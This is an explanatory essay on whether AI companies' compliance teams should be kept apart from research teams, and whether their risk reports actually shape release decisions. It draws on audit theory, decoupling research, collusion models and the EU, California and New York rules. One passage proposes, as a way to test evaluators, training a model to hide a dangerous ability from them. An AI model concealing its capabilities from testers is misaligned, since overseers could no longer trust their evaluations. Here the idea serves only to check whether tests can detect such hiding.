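# Compliance teams kept apart from research teams at AI companies, and whether their reports inform decisions

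## What compliance, research and assurance teams do, and how they can be separated

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish several kinds of documents about the dangers of those models. A safety framework is a company's policy on how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. A system card comes out with a particular model and covers its tests, risks and safeguards. In a risk report, a company argues how large the overall risk from its models is, given their capabilities and safeguards. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the concept of safety frameworks in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have published one, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

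Several groups of staff contribute to these documents. The research team trains, studies and tests the models, and includes people who do safety research. Compliance staff make sure that the company meets its legal duties and published commitments, and document that it does. Other people do assurance, which means checking whether the company manages its risks as it claims, on behalf of someone who must rely on the answer.

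A company can combine its compliance and assurance teams with its research teams or keep them separate. Separation may protect assessors from pressure, since people with a different boss have less to fear from delivering bad news, but it may also leave them unaware of what the researchers know. It is an open question whether separation makes their reports more truthful, less useful, or both.

### One release, from test to regulator

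OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's life into three stages. The model first runs in sealed-off computing environments for research, is then deployed inside the company under close monitoring, and is finally deployed to the public. Risky decisions therefore come up well before the public release.

Before launching a model, OpenAI tests what it can do and how well its safeguards hold. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group then reviews one report on capabilities and another on safeguards, judges how much risk remains, and recommends whether to deploy. The group consists of leaders from different parts of the company. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's safety framework, top management can approve or reject the group's advice, and a board committee oversees those decisions.

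That procedure dates from April 2025 and may change. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a new version was coming. It is also somewhat unclear who runs the tests. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes the dispute.

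OpenAI prepares separate documents for outsiders. According to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its legal obligations, the results of the risk assessment go into a Safety and Security Model Report, and OpenAI also publishes details in a system card. One subsidiary, OpenAI OpCo LLC, is responsible for complying with California's law on frontier AI, and another, OpenAI Ireland Limited, is responsible for complying with the European Union's code of practice. The legal department manages updates to the framework.

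Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), provides for a risk report every three to six months, on a different schedule from the system cards that accompany new models. In-house subject experts assess the risks and draft the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then approve the report and decide what to do about developing and deploying the models. The board generally learns of these decisions afterwards.

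The decision usually involves how to release a model as well as whether to release it. Anthropic released one 2026 model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that block work in risky areas of biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5, for a small number of trusted partners, has those safeguards lifted. A bad test result can lead a company to switch from one such arrangement to another without stopping the launch.

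### The Three Lines Model

The auditing profession's standard scheme for assigning responsibility for managing risk is the Three Lines Model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA, 2020) issued as a revision of the older Three Lines of Defense. The board sits above all three lines, delegates the running of the company to management, and needs a way to find out whether management is doing it well. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes what the scheme would look like in an AI company.

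The first line makes the product and is responsible for managing its risks. Schuett assigns this role in a medium-sized research lab to the research leads, with the chief technology officer or chief scientist ultimately responsible. Suppose a team training a coding model finds that the model can break into well-defended computers. The research lead has to get safeguards built and report what remains unsolved. She can ask the compliance department for help, but she remains responsible for the risk.

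The second line gives expert help to the first, and also monitors and challenges it. It includes risk managers and most legal and compliance staff. A compliance officer might read the test plan for the coding model, notice that the company has promised to test with the safeguards switched off, and ask why nobody has scheduled that test. Schuett places lawyers who only advise in the second line, but those responsible for ensuring compliance in the first.

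The third line is internal audit, a team inside the company that is independent of management and reports to the board on whether controls work. An internal auditor might check whether the promised tests happened before each of last year's releases, and what happened to the compliance officer's objections. The auditor would not help decide on the next release. The IIA wants internal auditors to stay out of management decisions and to decline to give assurance on activities they were recently responsible for, since they would be assessing their own work.

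The term "internal audit" causes some confusion because many people use it for any audit by a company's own staff. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, uses it only for a team that reports to the board, and argues that AI companies should have one. Researchers who attack their own company's model to find its weak points do valuable work, but they are not an internal audit team in this sense.

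A safety research team can do first-line or second-line work, depending on its current task. Researchers who build a safeguard, or run the tests that a release requires, are managing the product's risks, which is first-line work. If they review another team's model and dispute its conclusions, they are doing second-line work. The IIA allows for this because it treats the lines as roles rather than departments, and one person can hold both of the first two. Schuett noted in 2022 that technical safety, ethics and policy teams could take on the second-line role but rarely thought of themselves as responsible for risk management. On the whole, he advised companies against giving them that role.

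Schuett cites a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries in which 75% said their organisation followed the scheme, but in 2022 he found no sign that the big technology companies or the AI labs did. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI now has a similar division. As quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), it asks companies to assign responsibility for risk oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. These roles correspond closely to the board and the three lines.

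Schuett found no good study of whether the scheme reduces risk, and its popularity is not evidence that it does. He did find plenty of criticism, mostly from finance, and much of it concerns the second line. Critics say that risk and compliance staff work too closely with the people chasing profit and come to share their appetite for risk. They also say that these staff often lack the skill to challenge the people they monitor, and may not realise that they see only what the first line chooses to show them. Moving compliance staff further from the research team would reduce the closeness, but it would not improve their skill and would probably make it easier for researchers to control what they see.

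### Independence and access

Independence is an assessor's freedom from the people being assessed, in reporting line, pay, appointment and career. Access is what the assessor can see and understand: models, data, staff, drafts and the reasoning behind decisions. People often assume that more of one means less of the other.

In the IIA's model, internal audit is the most independent of the three lines because the board hires and fires its head. The IIA also says that "independence does not imply isolation," and internal audit is supposed to have "unfettered access" to people, resources and data. Compliance staff may report directly to the board, and the law requires this at some regulated banks, but the IIA holds that they are never fully independent of management because their advice and objections are part of how management decides.

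Auditors can be given different degrees of access. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, sort what an auditor might see into four kinds of information. Structural information, such as policies and organisation charts, is enough to confirm that a safety committee exists. Procedural information, which includes internal reports and the design of controls, can show what the committee is meant to do. Operational information, such as staff interviews and incident records, can show what it did. Technical information, which covers test results, logs and code, allows an auditor to check whether the numbers the committee looked at were sound.

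Gomez and colleagues point out that technical access improves assurance but gives more people a chance to leak or steal secrets. An in-house auditor keeps secrets inside the company but raises more doubt about independence. Schuett warns that outside auditors may lack context, and that companies may not want to show them sensitive research. Independence and access therefore tend to trade off at AI companies, largely because the material is so sensitive, though a company that gave its internal auditors full access could in principle have both.

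### Three separations that people confuse

When someone complains that a company keeps compliance apart from research, the complaint can mean at least three different things.

One way to separate the teams is to give them separate reporting lines, which determine who can dismiss, promote or reward the assessor. A compliance chief whom only the board can dismiss could still sit in on the research team's weekly meetings, open any test log, and send the same report to the chief executive and the regulator. Official guidance tends to favour this arrangement. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends putting the development and testing of AI systems under separate management, so that testers can make course corrections independently. The same list recommends regular communication among everyone who works on risk.

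Separation of information concerns what the assessor sees. A compliance officer might work for the head of research, who also decides his bonus. The testers send him a two-page summary, and he never learns about the runs that went badly. He writes one report from the summary, which both executives and regulators use. This is about the worst position for an assessor, because he has no protection and knows little about the tests, even though the organisation chart shows compliance and research together.

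A company can also separate its documents, writing one for the regulator and another for internal decisions. For example, a single research lead might run the tests, write a blunt memo for the launch meeting, and then write a cautious filing for the authorities. She has one boss and all the information, so only the documents are separate. Whether that matters depends on what she left out of the filing.

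Anthropic and OpenAI each keep one document for legal requirements and another for their own safety policy. Anthropic announced in December 2025 that a new Frontier Compliance Framework would serve California's law and other regulation, while its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain a voluntary statement of what it thinks best practice should be. OpenAI (2026) similarly says that its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation, and that its Frontier Governance Framework applies the relevant parts of it to legal requirements. The companies explain that laws define their terms differently and that their own policies go further in places. This is plausible, though a suspicious reader may suspect that one document is for show and only the other is used. Separate frameworks also need not mean separate reports, since Anthropic's system card for its model Claude Mythos Preview covers tests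 under both of the company's frameworks.

Compliance and research teams are fully separated only when no information or influence passes between them. Separate managers or separate documents do not show that this is the case.

### When a report is performative

A report is performative if no possible finding would have changed the decision it describes, or if it arrived too late to affect that decision.

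Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because of its large jump in capabilities, and instead gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity. By the company's account, then, evidence about the model changed a release decision. Anthropic announced the decision in the system card, so the finished card came too late to affect it, although the findings in the card were available in time. Anthropic says it will use those findings when it releases later models, so the card could still inform those decisions.

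It is easier to tell whether findings inform decisions when a company has fixed their consequences in advance. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model Astra had met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, meaning roughly that it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, that finding triggers a requirement for stronger safeguards, which a lower result would not have triggered. However, OpenAI also writes the framework, and Constantin reported that the company was rewriting it after Astra came near the threshold. A rewrite can tighten or loosen a rule, but either way the company can change the consequence of a finding by changing the framework.

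An accurate report is still performative if it cannot affect the decision it is meant to inform. Suppose a company releases a model on the first of the month, as it promised customers, and the testers finish an accurate report on the tenth. The report is too late to affect the launch. Finishing on time would not have helped if the chief executive had already decided to launch whatever the testers found. But if executives would have held the model back after a bad result, and the testers ran the test badly and reported a good one, the report was not performative, even though it was wrong, because a different result would have changed the decision.

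A report written for outsiders can also affect work inside the company. Engineers who know that the system card will state how often their safeguard fails may spend the month before launch fixing it. The launch then goes ahead as planned, but with a safer model. Anthropic relies on a similar effect. It publishes its safety goals partly as what the *Responsible Scaling Policy* calls a "forcing function" for work that would otherwise struggle to get priority. It also promises to show unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees, any of whom could notice a claim that does not match what they see at work. Since a report can be performative about the release and still change how people prepared for it, it makes sense to apply the test to one decision at a time.

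Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether a report informed a release decision, because they can see the report and the release but not which findings would have stopped the release. Dated drafts and thresholds that the company set before testing help. The best evidence is probably a launch that the company delayed or changed after a bad result, though a company that has never delayed or changed a launch may never have had a bad result.

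## Theories of why reports come apart from decisions

In the 1970s most theories of organisation assumed that companies have departments, policies and procedures because these help to coordinate work. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, pointed out that researchers who studied real organisations had often found people breaking rules, leaving decisions unimplemented, and running inspections too vague to coordinate much. Meyer and Rowan tried to explain why organisations built such structures anyway, and much of the later work on decoupling starts from their explanation. Decoupling is a gap between an organisation's formal policies and its daily practice, or between its practice and the goal that the practice should serve.

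### Structures that earn legitimacy

Meyer and Rowan argued that certain formal structures bring legitimacy because people come to see them as signs of a properly run organisation, whether or not anyone has shown that they work. A company without a safety department, for example, looks negligent and may have to pay damages in court or higher insurance premiums.

Documents can bring legitimacy too. Meyer and Rowan give the example of econometric analyses, which "no one may read, understand, or believe," but which still reassure investors and customers. If a plan fails, managers can point to the analysis as proof that they acted prudently. Even an analysis that doesn't influence a decision is useful for winning support beforehand and deflecting blame afterwards.

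General rules often fit particular jobs badly, so a company that strictly enforced its own procedures would keep producing evidence of the poor fit. According to Meyer and Rowan, organisations avoid this by leaving the procedures in place but letting professionals use their own judgement. They also keep their goals vague and avoid collecting data on results. Meyer and Rowan say that hospitals aim to treat patients rather than cure them, and try to ignore information on cure rates. An AI company might similarly report how many tests it ran on a model, but say little about how many dangerous behaviours those tests would miss.

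Meyer and Rowan also predict that such organisations will keep inspection to a minimum, since it might turn up something embarrassing and implies that people are not acting in good faith. Outsiders such as boards, accrediting agencies and governments often cooperate by accepting credentials at face value, because that is more comfortable than checking.

None of this has to involve fraud. Meyer and Rowan think that staff who believe in the organisation often work hard behind the scenes to make things turn out well, and they take no position on whether society is worse off. An AI company could have a purely ceremonial review committee and conscientious researchers who fix the real problems among themselves. Its compliance report would give a false picture of how the company handles risk, though the company might handle risk quite well.

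The theory applies more to products that are hard to inspect. Customers and governments can inspect a car, so a carmaker has to make its procedures work, but an education is much harder to inspect. AI models seem to be easy to inspect in some ways and hard in others. Customers soon notice if a model writes bad code, but they cannot tell whether its chance of causing a catastrophe is one in a thousand or one in a million. On this theory, an AI company's reports on catastrophic risk should be less closely tied to its daily work than its measurements of coding ability are.

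Meyer and Rowan suggested experiments that could test their theory, such as checking whether banks lend more to firms that attach econometric projections to their plans. If banks judged the projections by their content and did not favour firms just for including them, that would count against the theory. The theory is harder to refute for a single company, because a sceptic can dismiss almost any report as ceremony.

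### Doing what the policy says, to no effect

Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguish two kinds of decoupling. In policy-practice decoupling, an organisation does not do what its policy says. For example, an AI company might promise to test a model with its safeguards switched off and never run the test. In means-ends decoupling, the organisation follows its policy, but the policy does little to achieve its goal. The company might run the promised test and file the results, even though the test cannot detect the danger it was meant to find.

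Bromley and Powell argue that growing demands for accountability and transparency push organisations to bring their practices into line with their policies. As they do, the gap between policies and practices becomes less important than the gap between practices and their intended results. This second gap is most likely where outsiders struggle to see what an organisation does, work out what causes what, and measure results. All three are difficult for catastrophic risk from AI.

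A compliance officer who is independent of the research team can insist that a promised test takes place without understanding it deeply. Independence therefore helps mainly with policy-practice decoupling, in which a company does not do what its policy promises. To notice that the test is worthless, the officer needs access to people who know what it measures, most of whom are on the research team. Such access helps mainly with means-ends decoupling, in which a company follows its policy but the policy does not achieve its purpose.

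Evidence that outcomes improve when companies carry out their policies would count against a charge of means-ends decoupling, but such evidence is hard to get for catastrophes that have never happened.

Decoupling can be unintentional. In *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) studied 17 multinational corporations through 359 interviews with people inside and outside them. Firms under identical pressures decoupled in different ways and for different reasons. Where parts of a firm responded without coordinating with each other, decoupling was sometimes intentional and sometimes unplanned. If an AI company's system card does not match what happens in its labs, the company may be deceiving people, or its teams may have failed to coordinate.

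### Symbols that courts accept

Companies care about legitimacy partly because judges do. In *When organizations rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues describe legal endogeneity, in which the organisations a law regulates help determine what the law means. A law forbids something, such as discrimination at work, without saying exactly what employers must do. Employers respond by setting up grievance procedures and anti-harassment policies. People inside the companies come to treat these as signs of compliance, and in time judges do too.

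Judges may look only at whether a company has a compliance procedure and not at what it does, which is dangerous if the procedure doesn't work. Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, analysed a representative sample of federal employment discrimination opinions from the 35 years after the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Employers did much better when judges relied uncritically on the presence of such procedures to decide whether discrimination had occurred. The theory would be wrong if judges routinely examined how the procedures worked, or if employers with empty procedures lost as often as employers with none.

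AI companies published safety frameworks before laws on frontier AI took effect. If a court someday treats the existence of a framework as proof of reasonable care, it will repeat the pattern that Edelman and her colleagues found.

Krawiec (2003), in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, explains why a company might want a compliance programme that does not work. In many areas, US law reduces a company's liability if it has an "effective" programme. Visible features such as an ethics code and training sessions are easy to copy, and courts have difficulty judging effectiveness, especially after the event. A company that profits from breaking the law can therefore adopt these features and keep breaking it. Law-abiding companies have to adopt them too, because the law treats companies without them harshly. An outsider who sees that a company has a programme then learns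 almost nothing about whether it obeys the law.

Krawiec describes a case in which an employee of the supermarket chain Publix complained informally to three managers about harassment, but the company's policy named other channels for complaints. In 2000 an appeals court held that Publix could not be treated as knowing about the harassment because the employee had not used those channels.

Legal risk can also make people less candid. In a 1992 discrimination case, a court admitted as evidence the examples of stereotypes that managers had given at a consultant's request. According to Krawiec, lawyers now advise companies to discourage managers from voicing opinions during diversity training that could be used in court. An AI researcher might hesitate for the same reason to write "this test is inadequate" in a document that a regulator can demand. She may say it in a meeting instead, and a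 compliance officer who works from the documents will not learn of it. The compliance team can lose access to information in this way even if nobody decided to keep it apart from the researchers.

Krawiec found only three large studies of whether the compliance programmes recommended by US sentencing guidelines deter lawbreaking, and none showed that they do. In one, companies with more of the recommended structures had more wilful and repeated violations of workplace safety law. The researchers suggested that companies might use the programmes as cover, but companies with a bad record may also have more reason to set them up. Krawiec accepts that most managers are probably sincere about preventing violations. The charge of cosmetic compliance would fail if companies with programmes broke the law less than otherwise similar companies without them.

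### Checks that produce comfort

In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power called audits "rituals of verification." He argued that auditors tend to check an organisation's system for controlling its work, because checking the work directly is expensive and often takes an expert. The organisation responds by producing records that are easy to audit. An auditor might confirm that a hospital has a procedure for reviewing deaths and that someone signed every form, without learning whether the reviews were any good. A clean audit still reassures everyone, and after a failure people usually ask for more auditing.

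In Power's account, auditing can go wrong in two ways. The organisation may decouple auditing from its other work, with one office satisfying the auditors so that everyone else can get on with their jobs. Or auditing may colonise the work, so that staff start doing whatever is easiest to record. An AI company risks decoupling if it separates compliance from research, and colonisation if it merges them, since researchers may come to prefer tests that yield a tidy number for the system card over messy experiments that might reveal more.

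*There is no such thing as audit society* (Maltby, 2007) disputes the diagnosis, as its title shows. *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (Power, 2024) answers critics with a model of the audit trail and how it shapes the organisation that produces it. The ritual theory would look weak in a company where managers regularly learned new things from auditors and changed the work as a result.

Disaster plans can provide comfort in much the same way. In *Mission Improbable*, Clarke (1999) uses the term "fantasy documents" for some plans that cover tasks nobody has experience with, such as delivering the mail after a nuclear war, but that organisations present as promises they can keep. Regulators and the public want to hear that someone is in control, so organisations borrow assumptions from smaller problems they know how to solve. In a review of the book, Guillén (2001) considers its main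 contribution to be the argument that such documents turn uncertainty into acceptable risk.

*Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf* describes the oil industry's spill plans for Alaska. For a spill of 4,000 barrels, planners expected skimmers to collect 1,000 barrels and shoreline crews another 1,500, more than 60% of the oil in total. Clarke would call 20% a success, and says no response on open water has ever achieved it. The planners had taken assumptions from small spills in fairly enclosed waters and applied them to big spills with little change. Government officials approved the plans.

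Guillén complains that Clarke wavers on whether fantasy documents do nothing or make matters worse. He suspects the latter, because people who believe in a plan become less careful. He also notes that Clarke describes realistic plans that did reduce the harm from disasters. So a plan is not a fantasy if its assumptions come from experience and it works roughly as promised. That standard is hard for an AI company to meet, because it has no past AI catastrophes to learn from. Almost any plan for a new kind of danger would count as a fantasy, which makes the idea less useful for telling good plans from bad ones. It would be fairer to ask companies to admit what they cannot control, which is close to what Clarke recommends.

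Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety*, look at individual tests and reviews. Regulators typically assume that an activity that demonstrates safety would also have revealed any danger. Rae and Alexander call an activity probatively blind when that assumption is false. Such an activity leaves people more confident in a system's safety than their knowledge of its real problems justifies.

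One case is the Boeing 787, which had two serious battery failures in January 2013. In 2006 the battery's manufacturer had driven a steel nail into a cell to cause a short circuit. From that single documented test, it concluded that a short circuit would not spread to other cells or start a fire. This belief influenced a risk assessment, which estimated that a cell would vent smoke less than once in ten billion flight hours. Both failures occurred within the first 52,000 hours. The manufacturer had also scanned every battery for defects, but investigators found that the scanners' resolution was too low to show them. Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) both reviewed the analysis, and neither found the problem. The FAA was independent of the manufacturer, but that did not help it notice the bad assumption.

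Rae and Alexander rule out other explanations. Sometimes nobody did the test, or nobody intended it to reveal anything. In other cases a test changed people's beliefs but they failed to act on it, as when executives understand a warning and launch anyway. Such a test was not blind, and the case is closer to a performative report.

Their method is weak because it works backwards from accidents. A good test of a safe system leaves everyone's beliefs unchanged, but so does a test that can't detect faults, and the two can look the same from the outside. One way to tell them apart in advance is to plant a known fault. Researchers could train a model to hide a dangerous ability and give it to the testers without telling them. If the testers find the ability, that is fairly good evidence that their tests can detect such an ability.

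### Collusion and withheld information

Economists explain the same gap between reports and decisions by asking what each person gains from telling the truth. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole 1985, published as a journal article in 1986), an owner relies on a supervisor for information about a worker. The supervisor may discover something that would cost the worker money, and the worker then gains by offering the supervisor a share of that money to keep quiet. Tirole's central point is that such coalitions can greatly reduce both supervision and communication within an organisation.

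In an AI company, the board could be the owner, a compliance officer the supervisor, and the head of research the worker. The head of research may be able to persuade the officer to hide a problem without a bribe, by influencing the officer's bonus or offering a more interesting job. The board can prevent this collusion by making sure that the officer gains at least as much from reporting a problem as the head of research can offer for hiding it. Separate reporting lines reduce the reward the board must provide, because they leave the head of research with less to offer.

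Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) add in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* that a supervisor can also agree in advance not to look. This is harder to catch than a false report because there is no bad result to hide. They find that the owner can ignore the problem if supervision is likely to produce information with little effort. By that logic, such an agreement is less of a concern when a compliance officer can open the test logs in a minute than when the officer must spend weeks reconstructing what happened.

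If assessors who depended on the research team reported as many problems as independent assessors with the same information, Tirole's theory would have little to explain. It is hard to compare assessors with the same information, though, because an assessor's independence may affect what people tell them.

*A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2007) considers a company board that both advises the chief executive and monitors him. If he tells the board more, he gets better advice, but the board can also interfere more effectively. An independent board monitors him more closely, so he may tell it less. Shareholders can therefore be better off with a friendlier board, because he tells it more.

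Compliance staff are in a similar position, since the second line of the Three Lines Model both advises and challenges. A research lead who wants advice on a worrying result may hesitate to ask someone who could block her launch. But this matters only if she can withhold the result. She can withhold less if the assessor sees every test run without asking, though she can still keep her interpretation to herself. Evidence that assessors learned just as much after becoming more independent would count against Adams and Ferreira's argument.

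### What a report is worth: an illustration

Some made-up numbers help to compare these problems. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model is unsafe. Releasing it gains 20 if it is safe and loses 100 if it is unsafe, and holding it back gives 0. Without a test, the expected value of release is

0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 18 − 10 = 8.

Now suppose that a test catches 80% of unsafe models, and gives a false alarm for 10% of safe ones. The company releases the model only if there is no alarm. It then releases 90% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones, so the expected value is

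0.9 × 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 100 = 16.2 − 2 = 14.2.

The test is worth the difference, 6.2. If the company would release the model whatever the test found, the expected value stays at 8, so the test is worth 0 and the report is performative.

In Tirole's story some alarms never reach the person who decides. Suppose that managers suppress half of them at random. The company now releases 95% of safe models and 60% of unsafe ones:

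0.9 × 0.95 × 20 − 0.1 × 0.6 × 100 = 17.1 − 6 = 11.1.

The test is worth 3.1, half of its full value. An assessor whom nobody can silence, but who knows less about the model, might catch only 40% of unsafe models, with the same 10% rate of false alarms:

0.9 × 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 0.6 × 100 = 16.2 − 6 = 10.2.

This assessor adds 2.2.

| Arrangement | Unsafe models held back | Safe models held back | Expected value | Value of the report |
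|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 0% | 0% | 8.0 | none |
| Well-informed assessor, company acts on every alarm | 80% | 10% | 14.2 | 6.2 |
| Same test, company releases regardless | 0% | 0% | 8.0 | 0 |
| Well-informed assessor, half of alarms suppressed | 40% | 5% | 11.1 | 3.1 |
| Free but poorly informed assessor | 40% | 10% | 10.2 | 2.2 |

With these numbers, the company does better with an insider when managers suppress half of the insider's alarms than with an outsider whose alarms they can't suppress. The outsider becomes the better choice only if managers suppress more than about 65% of the insider's alarms. However, I have assumed that managers suppress alarms at random.

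 If half of the correct alarms disappear and all of the false ones get through, the insider's report is also worth only 2.2.

A company could instead free the insider from pressure. That would raise the value of the report from 3.1 to 6.2 if the research team kept sharing everything. If researchers became more guarded, as Adams and Ferreira would expect, the assessor would catch fewer unsafe models. If false alarms stayed at 10%, the change would still make the report more valuable as long as the assessor caught more than 49% of unsafe models. Whether to separate compliance from research therefore depends on how many warnings pressure now suppresses and how much information the assessor would lose, both of which a company could try to estimate.

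Even an honest report from an independent, well-informed assessor may not change a company's decision. After an alarm from the good test, there is a 47% chance that the model is unsafe. Releasing it would lose the company 36.5 on average if it bore all of the harm. But if the company bears only 20 of the 100 in harm and other people bear the rest, release gains it about 1.2 on average. A company that cares only about its own profit will then release the model despite the report. To change that decision, someone would need the power to stop the launch or to make the company bear more of the harm.

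The company might publish the report anyway. If customers worth 2 to the company would refuse to buy a model without a report, the report is worth 2 to the company even if nobody there reads it. This is Meyer and Rowan's explanation in economic terms.

### When talk becomes practice

*CSR as aspirational talk* (Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen, 2013) defends some gaps between what companies say about corporate social responsibility and what they do. It argues that a company that announces ideals it does not yet meet may move towards them, because the announcement raises expectations and gives employees and critics a standard to hold the company to. It also argues that if critics insist that companies describe only what they already do, companies will promise less and have less to live up to. Scholars in this tradition call such talk "performative" because it can help to bring about what it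 describes. This is nearly the opposite of the everyday sense, in which a performative report is one produced for show.

Anthropic's hope that published goals will act as a forcing function rests on an argument of this kind. It also fits Meyer and Rowan's observation that people who believe in an organisation's public image often work to make the organisation match it. Even a symbolic structure may be useful to someone. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), a review of Edelman's book on civil rights law, suggests future research into the conditions under which symbolic structures might be effective.

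Some of those conditions are easy to guess for an AI company. Staff have to know what the company has promised, be able to see whether it is keeping the promise, and be able to complain without seriously harming their careers. The promise also has to stay in place after it becomes inconvenient, because a company that rewrites each commitment when it starts to limit what the company can do will not learn much from its own talk.

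Aspirational talk can also replace action. Executives may feel they have dealt with a risk once they have published a policy about it, much as Guillén fears that people relax once they have a plan. If the optimistic theory is right, the gap between what the company says and what it does should narrow over time, and employees should cite the published text when arguing for more safety work. If the gap persists, or closes only because the company weakens its promise, the talk has probably had little effect.

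Where a company places its compliance staff affects whether their reports inform decisions. If only compliance staff and lawyers read the safety framework, an engineer will not know that it promised a test, or to ask for the results before a launch.

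## What laws, prosecutors and investors ask companies to write down

Lawmakers can require AI companies to publish documents, set up independent checks, or show that the findings of those checks changed a decision. Documents are the easiest to verify, since anyone can see whether a company has posted a framework on its website. Evidence about decisions is much harder to get. The new US state laws mostly require documents, while the European Union's code of practice also covers who should do the checking and how a company decides to release a model. The most direct questions about decisions are in older US guidance on corporate crime and on banks' financial models.

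### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission appointed independent experts to draft the part of a code of practice that deals with these models, and companies can sign the code as a way of complying with the Act. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories. Meta declined to sign, so it has to show by other means that it complies.

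The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets out who can hold the code's four risk roles, which resemble those of the Three Lines Model. A board committee oversees the whole process. The executives who run research and product development own the risks. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, who must not also run research or products, supports and monitors the work and takes charge of risk assessments. Someone such as the head of internal audit gives the board assurance that the process is adequate. A company that does all this can presume that it has met the requirement. A company that organises itself differently has to show that its own arrangement meets the requirement.

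The code separates the chief risk officer from the head of research, but both may answer to a chief executive who sets their bonuses and wants to launch a model. The protection is vaguer for staff below them. The code lists "sufficient independence" for assessment staff only as one example of a healthy risk culture, alongside anonymous staff surveys.

The rules on access are more concrete. Companies must give the people who manage risk appropriate staff, money, computing power and information. Teams that test models need relevant technical expertise, such as a PhD or three years' work in the field, and adequate access to the model, including versions with the fewest safeguards. They also need enough time, and the code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests. An assessment team that met these conditions would have a boss outside research but would not be isolated from it.

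Companies must also bring in outside evaluators who don't depend on them financially or operationally. They can skip this if the model is about as safe as one they have already assessed. They can also skip it if they search for qualified evaluators and find none, but they must then treat the missing evaluation as a source of uncertainty.

The code links findings to decisions more firmly than the US state laws do. A company may develop, release or use a model only if it judges the risks acceptable under criteria in its own framework. Otherwise, it must restrict or withhold the model as necessary, add safeguards, and assess the risks again. It must also send a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies. In the report, the company must explain why the risks are acceptable, what would undermine that judgement, and how it decided to go ahead, including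 whether and how outside evaluators influenced the decision. The AI Office can also ask for a record of the company's key decisions about risk.

A company can describe a decision without showing that a different finding would have changed it. The AI Office could learn more by asking for the records of several launches and checking whether the company delayed any of them.

The report is due by the day the model goes on the market. The AI Office may give a company acting in good faith up to 15 more business days to send the full version, if an interim version gives the reasons for proceeding. So the report generally comes too late for the AI Office to influence the launch, although it can still matter afterwards. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's powers to demand information, inspect models and order recalls were to begin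 on August 2, 2026. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has applied since January 2026. Its strictest rules apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenue of over $500 million in the previous year. These developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework, which the law calls a "frontier AI framework". It must describe how the company approaches ten topics, including reviewing risk assessments as part of the decision to deploy a model, and internal governance to ensure that staff carry out the framework.

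SB 53 leaves the approach to the company. A company could probably satisfy the law with a framework stating that its chief scientist reads the test results and decides alone. The law doesn't require a compliance officer, an internal auditor, or any separation between the people who build a model and the people who assess it.

With each new model, the company must publish a transparency report that summarises its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. A system card can serve as this report. The company also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from its internal use of its models, normally every three months.

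SB 53 does more for individual employees than for compliance departments. Large developers must let staff who work on the risk of serious incidents report dangers anonymously inside the company. The company must update the employee monthly on its investigation and share these reports every quarter with its officers and directors, except any accused in them. A tester can therefore get a warning to the board even if her manager cut it from the official assessment.

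Earlier versions of the bill were stricter. The bill history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) shows that legislators dropped requirements for annual independent audits from 2030 and for companies to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail". According to a California Legislature analysis, they also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, excused false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith, and removed risk assessments for internal models from the public disclosure requirements.

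The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027, and closely follows California's law. Companies must describe "in detail" in their framework how they handle the same ten topics, and they must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. New York's bill also lost an audit requirement before becoming law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. But a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will enforce the reporting rules, and the department may consider adding to them. It could, for instance, ask companies to list the launches they changed because of a test.

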